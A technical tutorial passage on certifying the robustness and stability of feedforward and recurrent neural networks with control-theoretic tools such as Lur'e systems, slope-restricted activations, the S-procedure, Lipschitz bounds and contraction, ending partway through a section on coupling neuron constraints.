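# Certifying feedforward and recurrent neural networks with control theory

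## Background: two kinds of network and one way of drawing them

A neural network is a function that alternates two operations. It multiplies a vector by a matrix of trained weights, then applies a fixed scalar function, called the activation function, to each entry of the result. Certifying a network means proving that a property holds for every allowed input, tested or not, and the certificate is the set of numbers or matrices that proves it. The property is nearly always a form of insensitivity, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output.

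Control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines and processes stable under disturbances, had proofs of this type long before neural networks had much practical use. Like neural networks, motors, valves and amplifiers combine a large linear part with a few nonlinear components, and the methods for analyzing them apply to networks with little change. How the methods are applied depends on whether the network has a memory.

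### Feedforward and recurrent networks

A feedforward network computes its output from the present input alone. In the notation of Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, with the letter $u$ for the input, a network with $\ell$ hidden layers is

$$x^0 = u,\qquad x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k)\ \ (k = 0,\dots,\ell-1),\qquad f(u) = W^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell .$$

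Here $W^k$ is a weight matrix, $b^k$ a vector of constant offsets, and $\phi$ applies the activation function entry by entry. Two common choices are ReLU, which is $\max(0,v)$, and tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. With a single neuron the whole network fits on two lines:

$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(2u - 1)$$
$$y = 3x$$

An input of 1 gives 3 and an input of 1.1 gives 3.6, so a disturbance of 0.1 in the input changes the output by 0.6, six times as much. The disturbance has no effect on the output for the next input.

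A recurrent network has an internal state $x_t$ that passes from one time step to the next. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, use a form that covers most of the usual variants:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B_1 w_t + B_2 u_t,\qquad v_t = C_1 x_t + D_{12} u_t,$$
$$w_t = \sigma(v_t),\qquad y_t = C_2 x_t + D_{21} w_t + D_{22} u_t .$$

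The vector $v_t$ goes into the activation functions and $w_t$ comes out. Again two lines are enough for an example:

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(0.5\,x_t + u_t)$$
$$y_t = x_t$$

If the recurrent network starts at $x_0 = 0$ and receives a single 1 followed by zeros, its next three outputs are 0.76, 0.36 and 0.18. A single pulse or error at the input therefore affects several outputs.

### Why a small disturbance matters

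An image classifier is the standard feedforward case. It computes one score per class and predicts the class with the largest score. For many trained classifiers, changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can flip the prediction. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, point out that these adversarial examples take fairly little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless the change is large. Tests with random noise therefore reveal little about the worst case. Input perturbations can also occur without an attacker. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, list compression, resizing and cropping as ordinary causes.

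A recurrent network faces disturbances at every time step. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general model for learned controllers in which one noise term acts on the state and another on the sensor reading. The starting state, which the user of a model seldom knows, is a further source of error that feedforward networks don't have. If the weight in the example is changed from 0.5 to 2 and the input is switched off, the state climbs from $x_0 = 0.01$ to 0.96 within ten steps, but falls from $x_0 = -0.01$ to −0.96. The initial error of 0.02 grows to 1.9 and stays there. With the weight at 0.5, any gap between two trajectories at least halves at each step, which is the simplest case of contraction.

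A recurrent network can be chaotic even if its state stays between −1 and 1. Manchester and colleagues note that a standard recurrent network with a saturating activation function always has bounded solutions, but that nearby trajectories can still diverge rapidly.

### The Lur'e form

Control engineers redraw both kinds of network in the same way. All the weights go into one box, all the activation functions into another, and two wires join the boxes in a loop:

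```
 input u ──►┌────────────────────────┐──► output y
            │  linear part: weights  │
        ┌──►│  (and state, if any)   │──┐
        │   └────────────────────────┘  │
      w │                               │ v
        │   ┌────────────────────────┐  │
        └───│ activation functions σ │◄─┘
            └────────────────────────┘
```

This is the Lur'e form, named after the Soviet engineer Anatoly Lur'e. The classical version, restated in *Ensuring Both Positivity and Stability Using Sector-Bounded Nonlinearity* (2024), has a single nonlinear component $\Phi$ and runs in continuous time: $\dot x = Ax + b\,\Phi(s)$ with $s = c^\top x$.

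A recurrent network fits this picture with little change. The linear box holds the state, and the loop runs through it, so the outputs of the activation functions at one step can feed back into them at the next. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, count recurrent networks among the Lur'e-type systems but observe that the external input often enters inside the activation function, as in the tanh example, whereas in the classical theory it enters linearly. Stability proofs still hold, because they compare two trajectories that receive the same input, but some controller designs for standard Lur'e systems do not apply directly.

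For a feedforward network the redrawing takes a small trick. Stack the outputs of all hidden neurons, layer upon layer, into one tall vector $w$. Manchester and colleagues then write the network as

$$v = D_{11} w + D_{12} u + b_v,\qquad w = \sigma(v),\qquad y = D_{21} w + b_y,$$

where for three hidden layers

$$D_{11} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ W^1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & W^2 & 0 \end{bmatrix},\qquad D_{12} = \begin{bmatrix} W^0 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix},\qquad D_{21} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & W^3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

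Although $w$ depends on $v$ and $v$ on $w$, the zeros on and above the diagonal of $D_{11}$ prevent circularity. Each layer receives signals only from the layer before it, so a disturbance moves one layer further with each pass around the loop and leaves after the last layer.

The loop of a feedforward network contains only weights in a strict order, with no delay or state. The loop of a recurrent network contains a memory in which a disturbance can circulate indefinitely, so only a proof about the recurrent network has to rule out build-up over time. The lower box, which holds the activation functions, is the same in both, so one description of those functions works for both kinds of network.

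### Slope restriction

That description is short. Pick any two points on the graph of the activation function and draw the straight line through them; its slope lies between 0 and 1:

$$0 \le \frac{\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)}{a - b} \le 1 \qquad \text{for all } a \ne b .$$

For ReLU, the slope is 1 if both points are positive, 0 if both are negative, and between 0 and 1 if they have opposite signs. For tanh, the derivative $1 - \tanh^2 v$ always lies between 0 and 1, so the slope of any connecting line does too. The sigmoid, a rescaled tanh, is flatter. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows that its steepest slope is exactly 1/4 and corrects earlier literature that gave 1. The old figure was a valid upper bound but four times larger than necessary, and multiplying bounds layer by layer repeats that factor in every layer.

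Write $\Delta v$ for the difference between two inputs of the activation function and $\Delta w$ for the difference between the outputs. The slope restriction then becomes a quadratic inequality,

$$\Delta w\,(\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0,$$

because $\Delta w$ has the same sign as $\Delta v$ and is never larger in size. From here on a proof can forget the curve itself and keep only this inequality. Whatever one proves about every pair $(\Delta v, \Delta w)$ that satisfies it holds for the real activation function too.

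### Proving an inequality with multipliers

The remaining tool is the S-procedure, a way to show that a quantity $q_0$ is never positive when another quantity $q_1$ is non-negative. It suffices to find a number $\lambda \ge 0$, called the multiplier, for which $q_0 + \lambda q_1 \le 0$ holds whatever the sign of $q_1$. When $q_1 \ge 0$, the term $\lambda q_1$ is non-negative, so $q_0$ must be at most zero.

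Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Take one neuron with a bypass, $y = u - \sigma(u)$, and look for the smallest $\rho$ that guarantees $\Delta y^2 \le \rho\,\Delta u^2$. The output difference is $\Delta u - \Delta w$, and the known inequality is $\Delta w(\Delta u - \Delta w) \ge 0$. The S-procedure asks for $\rho$ and $\lambda \ge 0$ such that

$$(\Delta u - \Delta w)^2 - \rho\,\Delta u^2 + \lambda\,\Delta w(\Delta u - \Delta w) \le 0 \quad\text{for all } \Delta u, \Delta w .$$

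Collecting terms gives $(1-\rho)\Delta u^2 + (\lambda - 2)\Delta u\,\Delta w + (1-\lambda)\Delta w^2 \le 0$, which is the same as saying that the symmetric matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1-\rho & (\lambda-2)/2 \\ (\lambda-2)/2 & 1-\lambda \end{bmatrix}$$

has no positive eigenvalue. The upper left entry must not be positive, so $\rho$ is at least 1. At $\rho = 1$ that entry is zero, and then the off-diagonal entries must vanish as well, which forces $\lambda = 2$. The last entry is then −1, and the condition holds. Since $\rho$ bounds the squared ratio, the output never changes by more than $\sqrt{1} = 1$ times the input change.

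For ReLU the answer is exact, since $u - \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ equals $\min(u,0)$. Adding up the two branches, 1 for the bypass and 1 for the neuron, is cruder and gives 2. This method allows for a neuron whose output falls as its input rises, which the slope restriction excludes.

The matrix condition in this example is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) because its entries are linear in the unknowns $\rho$ and $\lambda$, and its eigenvalues must all have the right sign. Minimising $\rho$ under that condition is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem, so any local optimum is also global. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1993) argued that a wide variety of control problems reduce to this form, and that computers can solve them numerically very efficiently, although very few have a closed-form solution.

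A real network has at least one inequality, and one multiplier, per neuron. When the S-procedure is applied to a single quadratic constraint, a suitable multiplier exists whenever the claim is true, except in degenerate cases. With several constraints, suitable multipliers still prove the claim, but they may not exist even when it is true. A failed search for multipliers therefore does not show that the network is fragile.

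### From a Lipschitz bound to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and a Lipschitz bound $L$ is any valid upper limit on it. For a classifier, such a bound converts directly into a guarantee about the predicted class. Let the margin $M$ be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no perturbation smaller than

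$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt 2\,L}$$

can change the label, with distances in the ordinary Euclidean sense. The $\sqrt 2$ is there because the attack can push one score down and another up at once. If the score vector moves by a distance $d$, the difference between two of its entries moves by at most $\sqrt 2\,d$.

Suppose the two highest scores are 2.0 and 0.6, a margin of 1.4. A bound of $L = 2$ certifies a radius of $1.4/2.83 \approx 0.49$. If the best provable bound is $L = 20$, the radius for the same network and image drops to 0.049. A loose bound is still sound, but the certified radius is inversely proportional to the bound.

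A large margin alone does not make a classifier robust. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same small photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56, a widely used deep image network, has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so any valid $L$ for that network is above 100. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, although its margin, by the formula, is only about 0.34.

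Most of the looseness in a certificate comes from overestimating the Lipschitz constant $L$. For a network without any special training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their bound exceeded the true constant by a factor of 39.9. Using one constant for the entire input space, instead of a local one for each image, added only a further factor of 1.13, and the remaining gap to the smallest perturbation that an attack could find was a factor of 1.82. Given these estimates, the upper bound on the global constant is the obvious thing to improve.

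The formula needs a true upper bound, which is easy to get wrong in software. The power method, a common way to compute the norm of a weight matrix, approaches the answer from below, so if it is stopped early it returns too small an $L$ and hence too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration that exploited broadly similar flaws in a published certifier. The program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Even a sound certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, whether or not that label is correct.

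### Two lineages

The recurrent side is older. In the 1940s Lur'e posed the problem of absolute stability, which is to prove that a loop is stable for every nonlinear component within given slope limits. Aizerman conjectured that it is enough to check every linear component within those limits, but counterexamples later refuted this in general. In the 1960s Popov, Yakubovich, Brockett and others found sufficient conditions, and Yakubovich and Kalman linked such conditions to matrix inequalities. In the 1990s, once computers could solve those inequalities, Suykens and colleagues treated recurrent neural networks as Lur'e systems and applied the theory to them. In 1997 Megretski and Rantzer brought the many separate criteria into a single framework of integral quadratic constraints.

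Work on certifying feedforward networks began as a security problem. Around 2013, Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues showed how easily small perturbations fool trained classifiers. Szegedy's group also multiplied the Lipschitz constants of the layers together and found the products very large. For several years researchers proposed defences without proofs, and attackers broke them about as fast as they appeared. Tsuzuku and colleagues cite a finding that many of the defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018 failed soon after the acceptances came out. Their own margin certificate dates from the same year. In 2019, the two papers by Fazlyab and co-authors applied quadratic constraints and the S-procedure from robust control to feedforward networks. One verified that outputs stay within a safe set, and the other computed Lipschitz bounds by SDP. From then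 on, work on feedforward and recurrent networks shared the same mathematics.

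## What a certificate promises for each kind of network

A certificate for a feedforward network usually limits how much a change in the input can change the output. A certificate for a recurrent network may prove any of several properties. It may cover a single resting state or every trajectory, and it may limit the output itself or the gap between two outputs. These properties have similar names, but a network can easily have one without another.

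### The Lipschitz constant of a static map

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, define the Lipschitz constant of a map $f$ as the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\|_2 \le L\,\|u-v\|_2 \qquad\text{for all inputs } u, v .$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the steepest slope of $f$, or more exactly the largest norm of its matrix of partial derivatives over all points where those derivatives exist. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions of the input space, so for a network with a single output, $L$ is the length of the longest gradient among those regions.

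The restriction to points where the derivatives exist matters in software. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give the example $2u - \mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, which equals $u$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but the machine-learning library PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at $u = 0$ because it sets the slope of ReLU there to zero. They also prove that such errors can occur only for a set of weights of measure zero, so random weights almost never produce them.

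Every feedforward network with finite weights has a finite Lipschitz constant. Multiplying by a matrix $W$ stretches distances by at most $\|W\|_2$, the largest singular value of $W$, and an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 does not stretch them at all. The whole network therefore satisfies

$$L \le \|W^0\|_2\,\|W^1\|_2\cdots\|W^\ell\|_2 .$$

For the one-neuron ReLU network of the previous section, the product is $2 \cdot 3 = 6$, which is exact. In deep networks the product can be far too large, but it is always finite because it has one factor per layer and the number of layers is fixed.

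### Stability, contraction and gain

Ordinary stability concerns one resting state of a network whose input is off or constant. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (Korda, 2022) gives the standard definition for a resting state at zero. The system is globally asymptotically stable if every trajectory tends to zero and if, for every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that every trajectory starting within $\delta$ of zero stays within $\epsilon$ of zero. The second condition rules out systems whose trajectories can start arbitrarily close to zero and still move far away before returning. Exponential stability adds a rate, $|x_t| \le C\alpha^t|x_0|$ with $\alpha < 1$.

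Contraction compares two trajectories with each other. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, require that two copies of the network with the same input sequence and starting states $a$ and $b$ satisfy

$$|x^a_t - x^b_t| \le K\alpha^t\,|a-b|, \qquad K>0,\ 0\le\alpha<1,$$

and here one pair $K, \alpha$ has to serve for all input sequences. No resting state appears in the formula. The input may vary forever and the trajectories may never settle, as long as they approach each other.

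The factor $K$ allows the gap to grow for a while. Consider the linear system $x_{t+1} = A x_t$ with a matrix that Manchester and colleagues use for another purpose,

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

In *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) call a discrete-time system strongly contracting if, in some norm, one update has a Lipschitz constant below 1 with respect to the state. The choice of norm matters because a gap between two trajectories can grow in one norm while it shrinks in another. For example, if the gap goes from $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$, then $(1,0)$, then $(0.5,0)$, its ordinary length doubles before it starts to halve. If the second coordinate counts five times as much, the lengths are 5, 2, 1 and 0.5, and any other starting gap in this system also shrinks at every step. Most of the work in a contraction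 proof is finding a suitable norm, and linear matrix inequalities can be used to search for one.

Gain concerns the path from input to output. Write $\|y\|_T$ for the square root of $\sum_{t=0}^{T}|y_t|^2$, the combined size of a signal up to time $T$. A network that starts at rest has ordinary gain at most $\gamma$ if $\|y\|_T \le \gamma\|u\|_T$ for every input and every $T$, with $y$ measured from its resting value. Incremental gain applies the same test to differences. For every pair of input sequences $u$ and $v$, the same starting state, and every $T$,

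$$\|y^u - y^v\|_T \le \gamma\,\|u-v\|_T .$$

The smallest such $\gamma$ is the Lipschitz constant of the network as a map from sequences to sequences, and the same $\gamma$ must hold for sequences of every length. If the starting states differ, Revay and colleagues add a term $d(a,b)$ to the bound, which depends only on the two starting states and is zero when they are equal.

Incremental input-to-state stability, or incremental ISS, covers both sources of error in one bound:

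$$|x^a_t - x^b_t| \le \beta(|a-b|,\,t) + \gamma\Big(\max_{s<t}|u_s - v_s|\Big).$$

The function $\beta$ grows with the initial gap and falls to zero as time passes. The function $\gamma$ starts at $\gamma(0)=0$ and increases, but need not be linear. The effect of a different starting state therefore fades to zero, and a lasting difference in the input causes only a limited difference in the state.

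### One neuron with feedback

The tanh neuron of the previous section, now with an adjustable weight $a$, is enough to see most of this at work:

$$h_t = \tanh(a\,h_{t-1} + u_t), \qquad y_t = h_t .$$

At the earlier weight, $a = 0.5$, the neuron is contracting with $K = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. If the inputs differ as well, the gap between two trajectories obeys $|\Delta h_t| \le 0.5\,|\Delta h_{t-1}| + |\Delta u_t|$. With equal starting states, taking the combined size of both sides up to time $T$ gives

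$$\|\Delta h\|_T \le 0.5\,\|\Delta h\|_T + \|\Delta u\|_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\Delta h\|_T \le \frac{1}{1-0.5}\,\|\Delta u\|_T = 2\,\|\Delta u\|_T .$$

The incremental gain is at most 2, and no smaller bound holds. For example, constant inputs of 0 and 0.01 lead to outputs that settle at 0 and almost exactly 0.02. Over any fixed number of steps, the gain is a little below 2. For other weights with $|a| < 1$, the bound is $1/(1-|a|)$, which is 10 at $a = 0.9$.

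The same inequality gives an incremental ISS bound with $\gamma(r) = 2r$, which differs in practice from the incremental gain bound. Suppose two inputs differ by 0.1 at each of 10,000 steps, so their combined difference is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01} = 10$. The incremental gain limits the combined output difference to 20, but on its own it would allow all 20 to occur at a single step. The incremental ISS bound limits the output difference caused by the input to 0.2 at every step.

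At $a = 1.2$ with zero input, the equation $h = \tanh(1.2h)$ has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.66. Near 0, a gap between two states grows by about 20% per step. Near ±0.66, the slope of the update is about 0.68, so both states are stable. If the network starts at 0 and receives a single input of 0.001 followed by zeros, its state reaches 0.66 within fifty steps and stays there. If the single input is −0.001, the state goes to −0.66 instead. The two input sequences differ by 0.002 at one step, but the outputs end up 1.32 apart and stay that way. Each further step adds about 1.7 to the sum of squared output differences, so the sum grows without limit and no finite $\gamma$ can bound it.

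The first $T$ steps form a feedforward network with $T$ layers, so they have a finite Lipschitz constant. At $a = 1.2$, that constant grows without limit as $T$ grows. A feedforward network does not have this problem because its number of layers is fixed, however long it is used.

This sensitivity is sometimes useful. The neuron with $a = 1.2$ stores one bit, the sign of a pulse that may have arrived long ago. In a contracting network the effect of any pulse fades exponentially, so contraction suits a model of a damped machine better than a network that must remember a setting indefinitely.

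### Which property implies which

Contraction is the strongest of these properties. For a recurrent network with finite weights it implies all the others. One update is a small feedforward computation, so it has some finite Lipschitz constant $\ell$ with respect to the input. Now take two input sequences $u$ and $v$ and turn one into the other one time step at a time. The change at step $s$ moves the next state by at most $\ell|u_s - v_s|$. After that step the inputs agree, so contraction shrinks the gap. Adding up the changes gives

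$$|x^a_t - x^b_t| \le K\alpha^t|a-b| + K\ell\sum_{s<t}\alpha^{\,t-1-s}|u_s - v_s| .$$

The powers of $\alpha$ sum to at most $1/(1-\alpha)$. This gives incremental ISS with $\gamma(r) = K\ell r/(1-\alpha)$ and bounds the incremental gain from the input to the state by $K\ell/(1-\alpha)$. The incremental gain from the input to the output is also finite, since the output is a Lipschitz function of the state and the current input.

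With a constant input, the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$ also shrinks geometrically, so each trajectory converges, and contraction makes them all converge to the same point. Gokhale and colleagues state that a strongly contracting, time-invariant system has exactly one equilibrium, which is globally exponentially stable. Incremental gain implies ordinary gain because one of the two inputs can be set to zero.

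Most of the converses fail, and one neuron is enough to show it. We add a constant offset $b$, so that $h_t = \tanh(a\,h_{t-1} + u_t + b)$, and compare four choices of $a$ and $b$.

| $a$ | $b$ | One resting state attracts all trajectories at zero input | Ordinary gain | Incremental ISS | Contraction | Incremental gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | yes, exponentially | 2 | yes | yes | 2 |
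| 1 | 0 | yes, but slowly | infinite | yes | no | infinite |
| 1.2 | 1 | yes, exponentially | at most 3 | no | no | infinite |
| 1.2 | 0 | no | infinite | no | no | infinite |

The network with $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$ would pass a conventional stability test. At zero input, its only resting state is near 0.974. From any starting point, each step reduces the distance to that state by at least a third, and an input $u_t$ adds at most $|u_t|$ to the remaining distance. The ordinary gain is therefore at most $1/(1-2/3) = 3$. But a constant input of −1 cancels the offset and brings back the two stable states at ±0.66. Two inputs that differ briefly and then both stay at −1 can leave the network in opposite states forever. A stable resting state and a finite ordinary gain are therefore not much evidence of how the network responds to small changes around some other input.

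At $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ the trajectories converge, but so slowly that the sum of the squared states is infinite, which makes even the ordinary gain infinite. A state that starts at 0.1 is still at about 0.077 after a hundred steps. Incremental ISS still holds because it allows a nonlinear $\gamma$. Constant inputs of 0 and 0.001 lead to states 0 and 0.14, so the difference between the inputs is amplified more than 100 times, and this factor grows as the difference gets smaller. Incremental ISS alone therefore gives no Lipschitz bound.

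A finite incremental gain does not guarantee contraction either. If a second neuron with $a = 1.2$ is added next to the first and connected to nothing else, the output stays the same, but the new neuron's state depends on its starting value forever. Inferring contraction from a finite gain requires further conditions, roughly that the input can reach every part of the state and that every part affects the output.

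For linear systems these distinctions mostly disappear. Manchester and colleagues observe that the difference between two trajectories of $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ under the same input obeys $\Delta_{t+1} = A\Delta_t$, which is also the equation for the state without input, so stability of the origin and contraction are the same property. An engineer trained on linear systems can easily assume the same of nonlinear networks, but there a stable origin does not imply contraction.

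One might hope to repair ordinary stability by checking it at each constant input in turn. That is not enough. Consider a ReLU network with two states, whose input is always 1 or −1:

$$x^1_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x^1_t + 2x^2_t + u_t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u_t),$$
$$x^2_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x^1_t + 0.5x^2_t - u_t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u_t).$$

Near zero, the update multiplies the state by the matrix $A$ above when the input is 1, and by the mirror image of $A$ when the input is −1. Under either constant input, small states decay to zero. If the input alternates, a small state $(\epsilon, 0)$ becomes $(0, 2\epsilon)$ and then $(4\epsilon, 0)$, so it quadruples every two steps until it is no longer near zero. Contraction excludes this case because its definition covers all input sequences, including alternating ones.

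### Bounded states can still be chaotic

A Lipschitz bound limits the ratio of the change in a network's output to the change in its input. Two outputs of a tanh neuron can never be more than 2 apart, but this alone does not guarantee robustness, because a gap near 2 would be a huge amplification of an input disturbance of one billionth.

With one neuron and no input, the worst that can happen is a wrong resting state or a swing between two values. Two neurons are enough for chaos. Replace tanh for the moment by its straight-line relative $\mathrm{sat}(v)$, which equals $v$ between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 outside, and let

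$$z_{t+1} = \mathrm{sat}(2z_t + 1) - \mathrm{sat}(2z_t - 1) - 1 .$$

For $z$ between −1 and 1 the right-hand side is $1 - 2|z|$, a tent with slope 2 on the left and −2 on the right. The state never leaves the interval from −1 to 1, but the distance between two trajectories doubles at each step as long as they lie on the same side of the peak. Starting from 0.1, the network runs through 0.8, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.6, and then keeps alternating between −0.2 and 0.6. Starting from 0.101, it stays close to the first trajectory for a few steps, but after ten steps it is at −0.424 while the first is at 0.6, so the gap has grown from 0.001 to 1.024.

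The tent map's slopes stretch the gap between nearby states, and its peak folds the interval back on itself, so the stretching can continue while the state stays in the interval. Replacing sat with tanh rounds the tent's corners, but the chaos remains for suitable weights. Proving that the states stay in a box therefore does not prove contraction.

### How hard the exact questions are

Both kinds of certificate settle for bounds, because the exact questions are hard. They are not equally hard.

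The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a feedforward ReLU network can be computed exactly in finite time by going through all the linear regions and taking the steepest slope. With 100 hidden neurons, each on or off, there can be up to $2^{100}$ patterns to check, about $10^{30}$. Scaman and Virmaux proved that no method avoids this kind of growth in general unless P = NP, because deciding whether $L$ is below a given number is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. P versus NP is still open, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, and nearly all researchers expect that P and NP differ.

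Jordan and Dimakis proved that even estimating the steepest slope within a factor of two, or of a hundred, is hard for distances that add up the coordinates or take the largest one. Their proof turns a graph into a network. Each vertex gets an input and a neuron, and the neuron switches on only when its own input is close to 1 and the inputs of all neighbouring vertices are close to −1, so two neighbours can never be on together. The weights are chosen so that the steepest slope equals the size of the largest set of vertices with no two adjacent. Estimating that size is among the hardest approximation problems known. The theorem rules out any polynomial-time algorithm that stays within a factor of about $d^{1-c}$, where $d$ is the size of the network's description and $c$ is any positive constant.

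As Jordan and Dimakis state it, the theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete logic problem, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Another of Fortnow's posts, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the new algorithm's running time as $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor, which grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every positive $c$. The published theorem therefore relies on a false assumption.

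The conclusion still holds, but for other reasons. The hypothesis was used only to support the hardness of the graph problem, not in the step from graphs to networks. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, list the result of Jordan and Dimakis as plain NP-hardness. They also report a stronger result, that approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. This follows because it is NP-hard to tell whether such a network is zero everywhere. The Lipschitz constant is 0 if it is and positive otherwise. An estimate correct up to some factor, however large, would also be 0 in the first case and positive in the second, so computing it would settle whether the network is zero everywhere.

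The refutation does remove the support for some finer claims. Froese and colleagues also showed, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that going through all the regions is essentially the best possible method when the input has few dimensions, and this is now an open question again. The new algorithm itself gives no reason to expect faster certificates, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even its better version amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

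For recurrent networks the exact question can be worse than slow. Korda proved that no algorithm can decide, for every linear system with a ReLU network as its controller, whether the closed loop is globally asymptotically stable. The problem is undecidable: any program that always stops must give a wrong answer on some instance, however much time it has. The proof starts from an older theorem that stability is undecidable for systems of the form $x_{t+1} = \mathrm{sat}(Dx_t)$, and rewrites the saturation as

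$$\mathrm{sat}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-1) - 1 .$$

In this construction the linear system adds no dynamics, so the next state is the ReLU network's output for the present state. The undecidable cases are therefore recurrent ReLU networks without input. The feedforward question involves examining finitely many regions, whereas a stability question involves following a trajectory through such regions for an unlimited number of steps.

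Stability can still be proved for particular networks, even though the general problem is undecidable. Korda's method uses a semidefinite program to search for a polynomial that decreases along every trajectory, and it handled examples with up to 50 state variables and up to 30 layers. A successful search proves that the system is stable. Otherwise, one can try polynomials of higher degree, but no formula can give the required degree from the weights alone. However, Korda showed that a suitable polynomial always exists on any bounded region of states under a technical assumption closely related to exponential stability.

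## Quadratic constraints on activation functions

The hardness results of the previous section all come from the activation functions. Without activation functions, a feedforward network would be a single matrix and a recurrent network would be a linear system, so exact answers would be routine. Certificates replace these functions with quadratic inequalities. Adding more inequalities can tighten the bounds, but each must be true, and a well-known 2019 method included some that are false.

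### One neuron, then a layer

Suppose the slope between any two points on the graph of $\sigma$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\Delta v$ is positive, then $\Delta w$ lies between $\alpha\Delta v$ and $\beta\Delta v$, so both factors of the product below are at least zero. If $\Delta v$ is negative, both are at most zero. Either way,

$$(\Delta w - \alpha\,\Delta v)(\beta\,\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0 .$$

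Multiplying out, and weighting the result by $2\lambda$ with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, gives the matrix form that solvers use:

$$2\lambda\,\begin{bmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{bmatrix}^{\top} M \begin{bmatrix} \Delta v \\ \Delta w \end{bmatrix} \ge 0, \qquad M = \begin{bmatrix} -\alpha\beta & m \\ m & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad m = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2} .$$

This quadratic constraint is called incremental because it concerns differences between two runs of the network. For $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, it reduces to the inequality $\Delta w(\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0$ from the first section.

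The slope limits can be local. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, bound each neuron's input over a region of interest, then take the smallest and largest slope on that interval. On the interval [−1, 1], for instance, the smallest slope of tanh is 0.42. A ReLU whose input stays positive has $\alpha = \beta = 1$. Its constraint is $-(\Delta v - \Delta w)^2 \ge 0$, which forces $\Delta w = \Delta v$, and the multiplier may take either sign because the expression is always zero.

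A layer of $n$ neurons satisfies $n$ such inequalities. With slopes between 0 and 1, adding them up with separate multipliers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n \ge 0$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \;=\; \Delta w^{\top} T(\Delta v - \Delta w) \;\ge\; 0, \qquad T = \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n).$$

Certificates for feedforward and recurrent networks both start from this inequality because it holds regardless of where $\Delta v$ comes from. In a feedforward network, $\Delta v$ is the difference that two inputs cause at a neuron. In a recurrent network, it is the difference between two trajectories at the same time step, and the inequality holds at every step. Hashemi and colleagues use the same format to bound a Lipschitz constant, by comparing two arbitrary inputs, and to prove that a feedback loop is stable, by comparing the current state with the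 resting state. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same constraint to build recurrent networks with a bounded incremental gain. The constraint goes into one matrix inequality for all layers in the feedforward case and into a dissipation inequality in the recurrent case.

### Coupling neurons

A diagonal $T$ ignores the fact that the neurons usually share one activation function. In a single run of the network, the input–output pairs of neurons $i$ and $j$ are two points on the same graph, so the slope restriction applies to them as well:

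$$(w_i - w_j)\big(v_i - v_j - (w_i - w_j)\big) \ge 0 .$$

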